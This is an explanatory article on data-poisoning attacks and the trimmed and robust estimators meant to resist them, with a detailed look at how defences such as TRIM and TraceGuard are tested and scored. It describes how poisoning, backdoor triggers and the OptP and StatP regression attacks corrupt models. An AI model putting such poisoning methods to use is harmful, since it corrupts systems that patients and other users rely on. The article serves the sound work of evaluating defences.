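# Testing data-poisoning defences on real datasets: trimmed and robust estimators

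## Data poisoning and the estimators meant to resist it

Data poisoning is the insertion of harmful examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker needs no access to the finished model. Many organisations gather training data from outside because collecting and labelling it themselves takes time and money, and anyone who can contribute data can try to influence the resulting model.

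If hospitals pool readings from patients' own monitoring devices to fit a model that recommends doses, a contributor who controls a handful of devices can send in false records. The fitting procedure treats these like any others, so they can shift the doses recommended for patients unconnected to the contributor. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) raises this danger for personalised medicine. In its case study on the blood thinner warfarin, an attack changed the doses of 75% of patients, by about 93% on average. Poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

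Statisticians developed robust estimators to handle faulty instruments and typing mistakes, long before anyone poisoned data deliberately. The error of a robust estimator stays bounded when a limited share of the data is arbitrary. Many of these estimators use trimming, discarding the training points or extreme values that some rule ranks as most suspicious. Defences against poisoning borrow heavily from this work, but it is harder to determine how well these methods work when an attacker chooses the bad points.

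### What attackers want and what they know

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on ordinary test data. Jagielski and colleagues call it an availability attack, because the model stops being useful to anyone. A targeted attack aims to change only the predictions for chosen test inputs, such as the dose predicted for one patient. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a label of his choice. The model learns to link the trigger to that label and later assigns the label to any input that carries the trigger. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes, a backdoor attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

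These aims differ in difficulty. An indiscriminate attacker has to change the whole model, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) poses the problem of how someone who controls 1% of the training data could increase test error by 10%. Targeted attacks require less control over the training set. They also barely change average test error, so a defence that keeps the average low may still fail to stop them.

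Formally, the indiscriminate attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another. He chooses a set P of poisoned points to maximise the error, on clean data, of the model θ*(P), where

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the training loss on D ∪ P,

and D is the clean training set. Every change to a poisoned point changes the model that training produces, so the attacker has to retrain or to estimate what retraining would do. What he knows about the victim decides how well he can do either.

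A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and even the trained parameters. This is seldom realistic, but Cinà and colleagues consider it particularly helpful for evaluating defences because it gives the worst case. The term "black-box" is used more loosely. The black-box attacker of Jagielski and colleagues cannot see the training set, but knows the features and the algorithm, and collects substitute data to prepare the attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classes attackers with such partial knowledge as grey-box. Cinà and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack against a stand-in model and then uses it against the real one. In a query attack, the attacker refines the attack by sending inputs to the real model and observing its outputs. An attacker may also know the defence,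 and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

### Counting the poison

Let n be the number of clean points, p the number of poisoned points and N = n + p the total. The poison ratio is α = p/n. The poison share is ε = p/N. Each follows from the other:

ε = α/(1 + α) and α = ε/(1 − ε).

A ratio of 20% is a share of 16.7%. The difference hardly matters at a ratio of 5%, which is a share of 4.8%, but a ratio of 50% is a share of only 33.3%.

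Papers use both the ratio of poisoned to clean samples and the poisoned share of all samples. Jagielski and colleagues define both, calling the ratio α and the share the poisoning rate, ε, though their formula for the rate misprints p/N as n/N. Cinà and colleagues use a percentage of poisoned data. *De-Pois* (2021), which describes a defence of that name, mentions an upper limit of 30% on the "ratio of poisoning samples", which could mean either measure. A 30% ratio is a 23.1% share, and a 30% share is a 42.9% ratio.

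This mistake matters for any defence that requires the user to set how much data to discard. If a dataset has 1,000 clean points and 200 poisoned ones, the ratio of poisoned to clean points is 20%. A defender who reads that figure as a share of the whole dataset removes 240 of the 1,200 points, at least 40 of them clean. The opposite mistake is worse. If the poisoned share is 20%, with 250 poisoned points out of 1,250, a defender who reads the figure as a ratio removes only 208 points and leaves at least 42 poisoned ones in place.

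### The trimmed mean and the breakdown point

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, a number that describes none of the five. Cut one value at each end and the mean of the remaining three is 3. In general, sort the N values so that x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍N₎ and choose a number k, smaller than N/2, to cut at each end. The trimmed mean is

T = (x₍k+1₎ + … + x₍N−k₎) / (N − 2k).

A larger k makes the estimate more robust but also introduces some bias (Oliveira and Resende, 2023, *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*). If the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are all genuine, their mean is 4, but the trimmed mean is still 3. For data with many features, the usual extension trims each coordinate separately, so the points cut in one coordinate don't affect which points are cut in another (Anderson and Phillips, 2025, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an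 Empirical Study*).

Statisticians compare estimators by their breakdown point. According to *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015), Hampel defined it in 1968 as the smallest fraction of gross errors that can drive an estimate beyond all bounds. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) defines it for finite samples as the smallest fraction m/N such that replacing m of the N observations with arbitrary points can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/N, since one bad value is enough, and the median has one of about 50% (*Robustness of deepest projection regression functional*, 2018). The trimmed mean's breakdown point is between these, at (k + 1)/N. In the example above, a second bad value is enough, since the trimmed mean of 1, 2, 3, 100 and 100 is 35.

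*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses another version of the definition, which adds arbitrary points to a good sample instead of replacing some of it. This is closer to what a poisoner does, and the fraction it uses equals the poison share ε.

### Families of defence

**Robust losses** keep every point and limit its pull. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, a residual being the gap between an observed value and the predicted one, so a record ten times as far off counts a hundred times as much. Peter Huber's loss of 1964, which Amemiya, in *Advanced Econometrics*, reproduces, is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For a residual z, in units of its typical spread, and a cut-off c,

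ρ(z) = z²/2 if |z| < c, and ρ(z) = c|z| − c²/2 otherwise.

Once a point's residual exceeds c, its pull stops growing. For estimates of a single centre, a very large c gives the mean and a c near zero gives the median. In regression, a point with extreme features can still drag the line, because its pull on the slope is its capped residual multiplied by its feature value. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, reports that regression by least absolute deviations, whose loss is linear throughout, has the same breakdown point in large samples as least squares, 0%.

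Fischler and Bolles (1981) introduced the **consensus fitting** method RANSAC in *Random Sample Consensus* and used it to work out a camera's position from landmarks in a photograph. RANSAC randomly draws just enough points to determine the model, such as two for a line, and counts how many others lie within a set tolerance of the result. If enough do, it refits the model on all of them; if not, it draws again. When a fraction w of the points is good and the model needs s points, it takes w⁻ˢ attempts on average to get a draw with only good points. That is 16 attempts when half the points are good and s = 4, and about five billion for a linear model with 100 coefficients and 80% good points.

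Fischler and Bolles also gave an example in which repeatedly fitting a line to all the points and deleting the worst-fitting one fails. Six of their seven points lie close to a line, and the seventh, a "poisoned point" at (10, 2), lies far off it. The poisoned point pulls the least-squares line so far towards itself that a good point has the largest residual. The first three deletions all remove good points and leave the poisoned one in the data.

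**Trimmed loss** goes back to least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. For each candidate set of coefficients β, square all N residuals, sort them, and add up only the h smallest, where h is at least about half of N. The estimate is the β that makes this sum smallest:

minimise over β: r²₍₁₎(β) + r²₍₂₎(β) + … + r²₍h₎(β).

The breakdown point reaches about 50%, the maximum for this kind of estimator, when h is near N/2. A larger h discards fewer points and gives better accuracy on clean data. For a covariance estimator built on the same principle, Hubert and colleagues typically set h at 75% of the points, which lowers the breakdown point to 25%.

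No formula gives the minimum, and there are too many subsets to try them all, so software searches for it. The routine in *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, starts from many random subsets. It refines each one by fitting it, computing the residuals of all the points, keeping the h points with the smallest residuals, and fitting again. It then returns the result with the lowest sum. This search can fail on data that the exact estimator would handle. Zuo gives a seven-point dataset with two bad points, a number that least trimmed squares should withstand, on which the standard routine in the R language returns the ordinary least-squares line. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) extends the method to incomplete records and to single bad entries. The same fit-and-trim procedure works with other training losses, and TRIM, the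 defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, applies it to regularised linear regression.

**Sanitisation** filters the data before training. An anomaly detector scores every training point, for instance by its distance from the centre of its class, and the defender deletes the highest-scoring points and trains as usual on the rest. However, the detector's estimate of what is normal comes from the same contaminated data. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this problem with 677 metal parts for television sets, each with nine measurements. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance picked out only a few isolated parts. Distances based on robust estimates revealed a strongly deviating group between the 491st and the 565th part, which had distorted the ordinary mean and covariance enough to look unremarkable. Statisticians call this effect masking, and it occurred here without an attacker.

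**Spectral filtering** computes the covariance matrix of the data, finds the direction in which the points spread most (the top eigenvector) and checks whether the variance there exceeds what clean data would show. If it does, the filter removes the points that lie farthest out in that direction and repeats the process. Anderson and Phillips explain how this can catch poison that is hard to spot point by point. In d dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution lie roughly √d from their mean, which is 20 when d = 400. If 10% of the data is poison in one tight cluster at that distance, no single point is unusually far from the mean, but the cluster moves the mean by 0.1 × 20 = 2 and raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to about 37. The filter they describe flags the data when the variance exceeds 1 + 3τ ln(1/τ), where τ is the share of corruption the defender expects.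 For τ = 10%, that threshold is 1.69. The Sever algorithm applies the same idea to gradients, which measure how each training point would change the model's parameters.

### Outliers and adversaries

Some random errors pull the estimate up and others pull it down, and the large ones tend to stand out. An attacker can make all the poisoned points pull the estimate in the same direction while keeping each one within the normal range.

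The definition of the breakdown point allows the bad points to lie anywhere, but it only guarantees that the error stays finite, and a finite error can still be ruinous. Jagielski and colleagues rescale all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1 and hold the attacker to the same range. The mean can never leave that range, so in the technical sense it never breaks down. But if the clean mean is 0.3 and poisoned points with a value of 1 make up 20% of the data, the mean rises to 0.44.

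One attack by Jagielski and colleagues draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to whichever extreme does more damage. The attacker does not need to know the training algorithm. Huber's loss and RANSAC identify bad points by their large residuals, and Jagielski and colleagues report that neither is robust against points of this kind, which resemble the clean data and pull the fit towards themselves.

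Theorists separate the two situations by their assumptions. In Huber's contamination model, a fraction of the sample comes from an unknown distribution. Oliveira and Resende use a harsher model, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample before choosing which points to replace, so he can remove clean points as well as add bad ones. Poisoning by insertion falls between the two, because a white-box attacker sees the clean data before choosing his points but cannot delete any of it.

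### Why the tests need real data

Experiments are useful even for robust estimators with proofs that hold against an adversary, because those proofs rely on assumptions about the clean points that real datasets may not meet. Jagielski and colleagues review earlier guarantees for robust regression and find that one line of work requires uncorrelated features of equal scale, several require light tails (extreme values no more common than under a normal distribution), and another requires that the features reduce to a few underlying dimensions. They write that such assumptions are "not usually satisfied in practice". Spectral filtering in the form above assumes a known covariance and well over d/τ² points, which means well over 40,000 points for 400 dimensions and τ = 10%.

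Real features are seldom normally distributed and independent of each other. House prices have long upper tails, word counts are mostly zeros, and measurements on the same patient are correlated. A filter tuned to normal data may flag legitimate extreme values as poison, or its threshold may be so loose that it misses the poison. Experiments on simulated data cannot show which error a filter will make on real data, because the experimenter chooses the distribution. Oliveira and Resende find that a regression method based on trimmed means often beats ordinary least squares, but all of their data are synthetic.

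Real datasets also contain minority groups that occur naturally. Hubert and colleagues describe a sky survey that astronomers had already cleaned of physically impossible measurements, leaving 132,402 objects. Ordinary distances suggested a single population, but robust distances revealed a second group far outside the usual cut-off. The astronomers recognised the majority as mainly stars and the second group as mainly galaxies, so a defence that trimmed by robust distance would have deleted the galaxies.

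## How a defence is tested and scored

Real datasets rarely come with a record of which points have been poisoned, so experimenters take a dataset they presume is clean and poison it themselves. They then know which points are bad and what the model's error would have been without them.

### The usual protocol

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang formally set out the procedure for testing a defence. One of their tasks is to separate spam from ordinary email in a collection from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails. Each email is represented as a list of 5,116 word counts.

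1. Split the dataset into a training part and a test part. The test part stays clean throughout. Many experimenters also hold back a validation part for choosing settings.
2. Train the model on the clean training part and measure its test error. This is the clean baseline, 2.9% for the linear classifier that Koh and colleagues use on the Enron data.
3. Craft the poison. Koh and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also sees the test set.
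4. Add the poison to the training part. Here the poison ratio is 3%, or 124 emails.
5. Train the model on the mixture with no defence and measure the poisoned error.
6. Apply the defence to the mixture and train again. The anomaly detector, fitted to the same mixture, discards the most suspicious 5% of each class, about 213 emails in all.
7. Measure the defended error on the clean test part.

Some attacks alter existing points instead of adding new ones. Each poisoned point then replaces a clean one, so the total stays fixed and the natural measure is the share of all points that are poisoned.

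The poison in these tests is nearly always artificial, because researchers need a complete list of the poisoned examples to count how many a filter catches. Nobody has such a list for the messages that corrupted Microsoft's Tay, for example. The results therefore cover only attacks that researchers have thought of and chosen to run. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how 183 papers evaluated defences against backdoors, found that the two most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and that none of the five most common was newer than 2021.

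"Clean" starting data is data to which the experimenter has not yet added any poisoned points. It may still contain wrong labels, faulty measurements and small genuine groups, such as the galaxies in the sky survey. The scoring counts the same error against a filter for deleting a mislabelled email, which may improve the model, as for deleting a rare but genuine one.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested their filter of the same name on poison-free collections of images with accompanying text to measure how much clean data it removes. It removed 5–10% of the examples when the collection had a single source, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources. Mixed sources are common in practice, and they produce clusters that a filter may mistake for an attack.

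### Choices that can decide the result

Many defences have to be told how much data to discard. An experimenter can supply the true poison ratio, but a real defender would not know it. This matters a great deal for some methods, as *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) shows for TRIM. Discarding a fixed percentage avoids the problem only if the percentage is large enough. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, Li and colleagues found that removing a fixed 5%, which could include at most a quarter of the poison, left one backdoor attack, BadCLIP++, with a success rate of 97.6%. TraceGuard chose its own cut-off and reduced the rate to 4.0%, but it missed the poison at all four of the lower levels they tried, which were all below 5%.

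Defences have other settings, such as the number of neighbours to compare or the strength of regularisation. If an experimenter picks them by looking at the final test error or the list of poisoned points, the defence benefits from information it would not have in real use. Some defences get a milder form of help, a small set of data known to be clean. Abad and colleagues call access to such data a standard assumption in backdoor research. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital that has some records from its own equipment, but much less so for someone who collects images from the web. Li and colleagues were stricter. They kept TraceGuard's settings fixed across all attacks and used the poison labels only for scoring.

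A defence's score depends on the attack used to test it. Only about 58% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues faced an adaptive attack, and Koh and colleagues warn that testing against basic attacks alone can give "a false sense of security". Basic attacks still belong in the test, because Abad and colleagues found that a defence which copes with a sophisticated attack sometimes fails against a crude one. With one clustering defence in place, BadNets, among the simplest backdoor attacks, still had a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

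New defences are usually compared with older ones. A researcher who tunes the new method but runs the others on their default settings will tend to find that the new one performs best. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method or tuning them all with equal effort. They used defaults in their own comparison and acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of the defences can perform.

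The number of runs also matters, because training a neural network involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same poisoned dataset may corrupt one network and leave the next unharmed. Some targets are also easier to attack than others. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) describe a targeted attack on image classifiers. To account for both kinds of variation, they draw 10 random cases, each with its own target image and desired wrong label, craft one poisoned dataset per case, and train 8 new networks on each dataset.

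Attack success rates can remain quite uncertain even with 80 networks. In one configuration the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, with a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors is 8% to 57%. Training more networks on the same 10 cases cannot remove the differences between cases. Running every defence on the same cases, as Geiping and colleagues do when they compare methods, helps because an easy target then makes the attack look stronger against every defence. Abad and colleagues repeated one backdoor test ten times for each defence. Accuracy on clean images stayed steady for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them, so a ranking from a single run might easily change if the test were repeated.

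Finally, testers have to decide whether to report the average or the worst case. Koh and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it substantially raises the error against every defence in the test. By the same standard, a defence would have to hold against every attack. TraceGuard's typical result looks very good, since the attack measure after filtering was at most 1% in 13 of 19 configurations, but it was 94% for an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. An attacker who knows these results will choose ToxicTextCLIP, so the 13 low results are little reassurance.

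An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the Witches' Brew attack on 900 combinations of target image and wrong label, and it succeeded 78.9% of the time on average. The attack succeeded in every trial for 58.7% of the combinations, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.4% of them. A defence tested on many of the difficult targets will get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

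### Measures of the outcome

An invented example shows how most of the measures work. A training set has 1,000 clean and 50 poisoned points, a poison ratio of 5%. A filter removes 60 points, 40 of them poisoned. The model's test error is 3% when trained on the clean data alone, 15% on the mixture, and 9% on the points left after filtering.

The defended error means little without the clean baseline. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the baseline is 11.9% for judging whether film reviews are favourable and 0.7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. A defended error of 12% would be an almost complete recovery in the first task but about 17 times the baseline in the second. For regression, where the model predicts a number, the comparison uses the mean squared error.

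Damage undone puts results from different datasets on one scale:

damage undone = (poisoned error − defended error) / (poisoned error − clean error).

In the example it is (15 − 9)/(15 − 3), or 50%. A value of 0 means the defence did not help, and a negative value means it made things worse. The value can exceed 100%, for instance if the filter also deletes mislabelled points that were harming the model before the attack.

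The percentage of damage undone, meaning the share of the added error that a defence removes, is unreliable when the attack did little damage. If the clean error is 3.0%, the poisoned error 3.4% and the defended error 3.2%, the defence has undone 50% of the damage. On a test set the size of Enron's, that 0.2-point improvement is two more emails classified correctly. The raw errors therefore need to appear next to the percentage.

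Ordinary accuracy is almost useless for measuring targeted attacks. In the standard configuration of Geiping and colleagues, it was 92.22% without poison and 92.08% with it, yet the attack changed the prediction for its target in about 90% of trials. The suitable measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the output he wants. Most papers on targeted attacks count a success only when the network gives the exact wrong label he chose. If he wants the network to call a particular dog a frog and the defended network calls it a ship, the attack counts as a failure, although the dog is still misclassified.

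Papers should report the attack success rate for the undefended model as well as the defended one, since a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the undefended rate. Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard removed every poisoned example in a test with an attack called CorruptEncoder, but the attack had succeeded in only 0.02% of cases before any filtering. They treat this test as a control and do not claim that it shows protection.

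A test should also report the model's accuracy on clean data, because a ruined model seldom gives either the attacker's label or the correct one. In tests on CIFAR-100 by Abad and colleagues, a defence called AIBD cut the average attack success rate to 0.0% when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, but it also left the networks with an average accuracy of 3.5%. Papers reported accuracy on clean data for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences.

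Many defences can be made stricter or more lenient, so a single pair of figures for attack success and accuracy may make them look better than they are. Adding random noise to each step of training, a technique from differential privacy, limits the influence of any one training point. Geiping and colleagues gradually increased the noise and plotted attack success and accuracy. Reducing the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. A plot like this lets readers choose their own compromise, which they can't do from a report of only the best setting.

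**Extra error on unpoisoned data** is the error that a defence adds when there is no attack. The experimenter measures it by running the defence on the original clean training set and comparing the result with the clean baseline. AIBD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged only 3.6% even with no poison in the data, so the networks' low accuracy was not due to the attack. Most papers in the survey do not discuss this extra error.

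It deserves more attention, because most training sets that pass through a filter may well contain no attack. Suppose that the filter in the invented example raises the error from 3% to 3.5% when there is no poison. It saves 6 points when an attack occurs and costs half a point when none does. If attacks occur with probability q, the filter lowers the average error only when

6q > 0.5(1 − q), that is, when q > 1/13.

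A defender who expects an attack less than one time in thirteen would have a lower average error without the filter, but might still want it if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

**Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs for which the defender can prove that the prediction is right and will stay right under any attack of a stated size. Voting is one way to obtain such a proof. For a spam filter, the defender could use a fixed rule to assign each training email to one of 50 groups, based only on the content of that email, then train a separate model on each group and have the 50 models vote on every test email. An inserted email lands in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 34 models vote "spam" and 16 vote "not spam", eight inserted emails can at worst reduce the result to 26 against 24, which leaves the verdict unchanged, but nine could produce a tie.

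Certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and the proof behind it applies only up to the stated number of points. Within that limit, the proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment with known attacks can only show that the damage may be at least as bad as what the experimenter observed.

**Running time** determines whether anyone can use a defence. About 5% of the papers in the survey report it. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, at least three defences failed to finish within 10 hours in some settings, and the successful runs together took more than 170 days of computing. They recommend reporting the time for defended and undefended training on the same hardware.

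### Measures of the trimming

An experimenter can also check filters and other trimming defences more directly by looking at which points they removed. The table shows the usual measures for the invented example.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming precision | Share of removed points that were poisoned | 40/60 = 67% |
| Trimming recall | Share of poisoned points that were removed | 40/50 = 80% |
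| False-positive rate | Share of clean points that were removed | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Expected catch of random removal | Points removed × poison share | 60 × 50/1,050 ≈ 3 |
| Gain over random removal | Actual catch divided by the expected random catch | 40/2.86 = 14 times |

Precision depends heavily on how much of the data is poisoned. With the same recall and false-positive rate but only 5 poisoned points, the filter would remove 4 of them and still remove 20 clean ones. Its precision would drop from 67% to 17%, even though it would distinguish poisoned from clean points equally well. Two precision figures are comparable only if the poison ratios are similar.

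A filter with a low false-positive rate can still delete more clean examples than poisoned ones when poison is rare. TraceGuard averages 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false-positive rate across the 19 configurations. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned, a filter with those averages would delete more than five clean examples for every poisoned one.

The number of points a filter removes also limits its precision. In the Enron protocol, the filters discard about 213 emails when only 124 are poisoned, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 58%. If a filter removes fewer points than the attacker added, the number removed limits recall instead.

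Detection accuracy, the share of all points that the filter classifies correctly, is the least informative of the common measures. In the invented example, the filter correctly classifies 40 poisoned and 980 clean points out of 1,050, so its accuracy is 97%, but a filter that removed nothing would still score 95%.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with random removal by deleting the same number of examples at random and training a model on the rest. The BadCLIP++ attack had a success rate above 87% after random removal and 4.2% after TraceGuard, so the reduction in data alone does not explain why the attack failed. They also used the labels to remove all the poison and trained models on the remaining data, which gives a rough idea of the best that any filter could do.

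### The filtering table in *Witches' Brew*

Geiping and colleagues describe an attack that makes barely visible changes to training images and leaves the labels correct. During training, the altered images push the network's parameters in roughly the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target image would. In their appendix, they test whether an outlier filter can find the altered images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes of 5,000.

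The poison share was 4%, or 2,000 images. The attack alters only images from the class that it wants the network to assign to the target, so all 2,000 were in one class and made up 40% of it. The figures for random removal confirm this, because 500 images drawn at random from such a class would include 200 poisoned ones, the number that Geiping and colleagues give. The counts below are their averages over six runs, and the percentages are calculated from those averages.

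| | Filter removes 500 images | Filter removes 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images removed | 248 | 467 |
| Clean images removed | 252 | 533 |
| Poisoned images expected from random removal | 200 | 400 |
| Trimming precision | 50% | 47% |
| Trimming recall | 12% | 23% |
| False-positive rate within the class | 8% | 18% |
| Gain over random removal | 1.24 times | 1.17 times |
| Poisoned images left | 1,752 | 1,533 |

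The filter's precision was 50%, compared with the 40% expected from removing images at random. Removing 1,000 images reduced the poisoned share of the class only from 40% to 38%.

The test also made the task easier by applying the filter only to the class that contained the poison. A defender who did not know which class to suspect would have to filter all ten. Removing 10% of each would delete 5,000 images to catch the same 248, for a precision of about 5%.

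The table gives only counts, not the attack's success rate against networks trained on the remaining images. Other results in the same appendix suggest that the rate would have stayed high. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with only 500 poisoned images in the training set, and the stricter version of the filter leaves three times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker designs the poisoned images to work as a group and the filter removes some of them. But the attack seems to work even after such losses. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it still succeeded in all five runs after the researchers deleted a random half of the training data.

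### Why trimming and error can disagree

In the invented example, the filter catches 80% of the poison but undoes only 50% of the damage. Both figures can be correct because damage need not be proportional to the number of poisoned points, and the points a filter misses may do most of the harm.

Some attacks need only a small part of their poison to succeed. Witches' Brew succeeded 95% of the time with 2,000 poisoned images and 90% with 500, so removing three quarters of the poison might lower the success rate by only about five percentage points. ToxicTextCLIP shows the same thing with a filter. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control experiment, Li and colleagues deleted only the poisoned examples that the filter had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they deleted all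 of the poison, the rate fell to 1.6%. TraceGuard also removed clean examples, which may explain the gap between 79% and 94%, although the two figures come from different experiments.

A filter with high recall can also reduce ordinary accuracy. It may delete too many useful clean points, or the poisoned points it removes may themselves be useful. When Li and colleagues used the labels to remove all of the BadCLIP++ poison, performance on clean data was 94.1%, compared with about 98% for the model trained on everything. The altered examples presumably still taught the model something about its ordinary task.

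A defence can also have low recall, missing many of the poisoned points, while the attack does little harm. Jagielski and colleagues expect this of TRIM, which keeps the points that best fit the current model. Some of those points may be poisoned, but the researchers argue that poisoned points close to legitimate ones contribute little to the attack.

An attacker who disguises poisoned data may weaken the attack. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked and changed both the images and the wording of BadCLIP++. The filter's recall dropped to 1%, but even without any defence the disguised attack succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 87%. Disguise worked better with a different backdoor attack. When the attacker varied its wording, recall fell to 13% and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

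Precision and recall do not apply to robust losses such as Huber's, which remove no points. Testers can judge these losses only by the error of the models they produce.

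## TRIM on health, loan and house-price data

TRIM applies the trimmed loss to linear regression. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested it on three real datasets and reported errors within 1% of the clean baseline, even with a fifth of the training data poisoned. In 2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* still ranked it as the state of the art. The 2018 results depend heavily on the attack used and on TRIM being told how many points to discard.

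### The algorithm

TRIM takes the N training points and the number of poisoned points, p, as input. The number of clean points is therefore n = N − p.

1. Pick n of the N points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of all N points under the current model.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model on those n points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the training loss on the kept points stops changing.

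TRIM can restore a point in the round after it discards it, so an early mistake can be corrected. The loss never rises between rounds, because step 3 selects the points that best fit the current model and step 4 fits the best model to those points. The loop must end because there are only finitely many sets of n points. In the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds and about 0.02 seconds.

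TRIM may still end with a poor fit. Its random starting set contains roughly the same share of poison as the whole dataset, so the first fit is close to the undefended model. TRIM can improve on that fit only if the poisoned points tend to have larger residuals under it than the clean ones. Software for least trimmed squares reduces this risk by trying many starting subsets, whereas TRIM as published tries one.

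### What the bound covers

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the best possible trimmed fit, θ̂, which has the lowest loss over all models and all choices of n points. For any α below 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean points such that

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · L(D, θ*).

Here MSE is the mean squared error, θ* is the model trained on the clean data D, and L is its training loss, including any penalty on large coefficients. At α = 20% the factor is 1.25.

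The n clean points are one of the possible choices, so the best choice has a loss no higher than theirs. At most αn of the points it keeps are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared errors of those clean points add up to at most n times the clean loss, and dividing by (1 − α)n gives a factor of 1/(1 − α), which equals 1 + α/(1 − α). This proof doesn't depend on how the data are distributed or how the attacker chose the poisoned points, so it also covers adaptive attacks.

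However, the bound leaves out some of the clean points. With 1,000 genuine patients and 200 false records, it covers only 800 of the patients. The other 200 might share a rare genotype and need unusual doses, and the best trimmed fit may have discarded them and kept the false records instead. The bound does not limit the error on these patients. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the 800 should be close to the error on all 1,000 because they come from the same distribution. That would be true if the 800 were drawn at random, but trimming selects the patients that fit well. If the squared error on the other 200 averaged 0.5, on a scale where all doses lie between 0 and 1, they would add 0.1 to the overall error.

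The bound also applies to the global optimum, but TRIM finds only a local one. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the local optimum is good enough. Those experiments use poisoning rates of up to 20%. The researchers define the rate as a share of all points, so at 20% the ratio of poisoned to clean points is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

### Two ways to make the poison

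**OptP**, the stronger of the two attacks, treats poisoning as an optimisation problem. It copies randomly chosen training points and, in most versions, sets each response to the opposite extreme, so an expensive house gets a price of 0 and a cheap one a price of 1. It then adjusts the copies one at a time. For each copy, it calculates how a small change would alter the trained coefficients and therefore the error, moves the point in the direction that increases the error most, and retrains the model. It stops when the error no longer grows.

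For least squares, the attack raises or lowers a point's response depending on whether the poisoned model predicts a higher or lower value there than the clean model. If earlier poison has raised the prediction, the attack raises the response further, which raises the prediction again, until the response reaches the maximum allowed.

The baseline was an attack that Xiao and colleagues had designed for classifiers, in which the attacker changes only the features. The new attack also changes the response, which made it much more damaging. For LASSO regression on house prices at a 20% poisoning rate, the baseline attack produced an error of 0.054 and the best version of the new attack produced 0.369. The version that did the most damage to a given model and dataset is called OptP.

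StatP, the simpler attack from the first section, rounds normally distributed points to the extremes and has to query the model to choose each response. On house prices it took about a tenth of a second, while OptP took more than five minutes. StatP usually did less damage than OptP, but for LASSO on loans it did 11% more.

### Datasets and rivals

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records available | Features after encoding |
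|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A patient's dose of warfarin | 5,700 | 167 |
| Loans | Interest rate of a loan on the Lending Club platform | 887,383 | 89 |
| House prices | Sale price of a house | 1,460 | 275 |

Encoding gives every category, such as each neighbourhood, its own column of zeros and ones. For the attack experiments, Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each dataset, split them into thirds for training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over five runs. They raised the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. The defence results cover ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, and LASSO, which penalises their absolute values and sets many of them to zero.

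A third of 1,400 is about 467 training records. For house prices, that is fewer than two records per feature.

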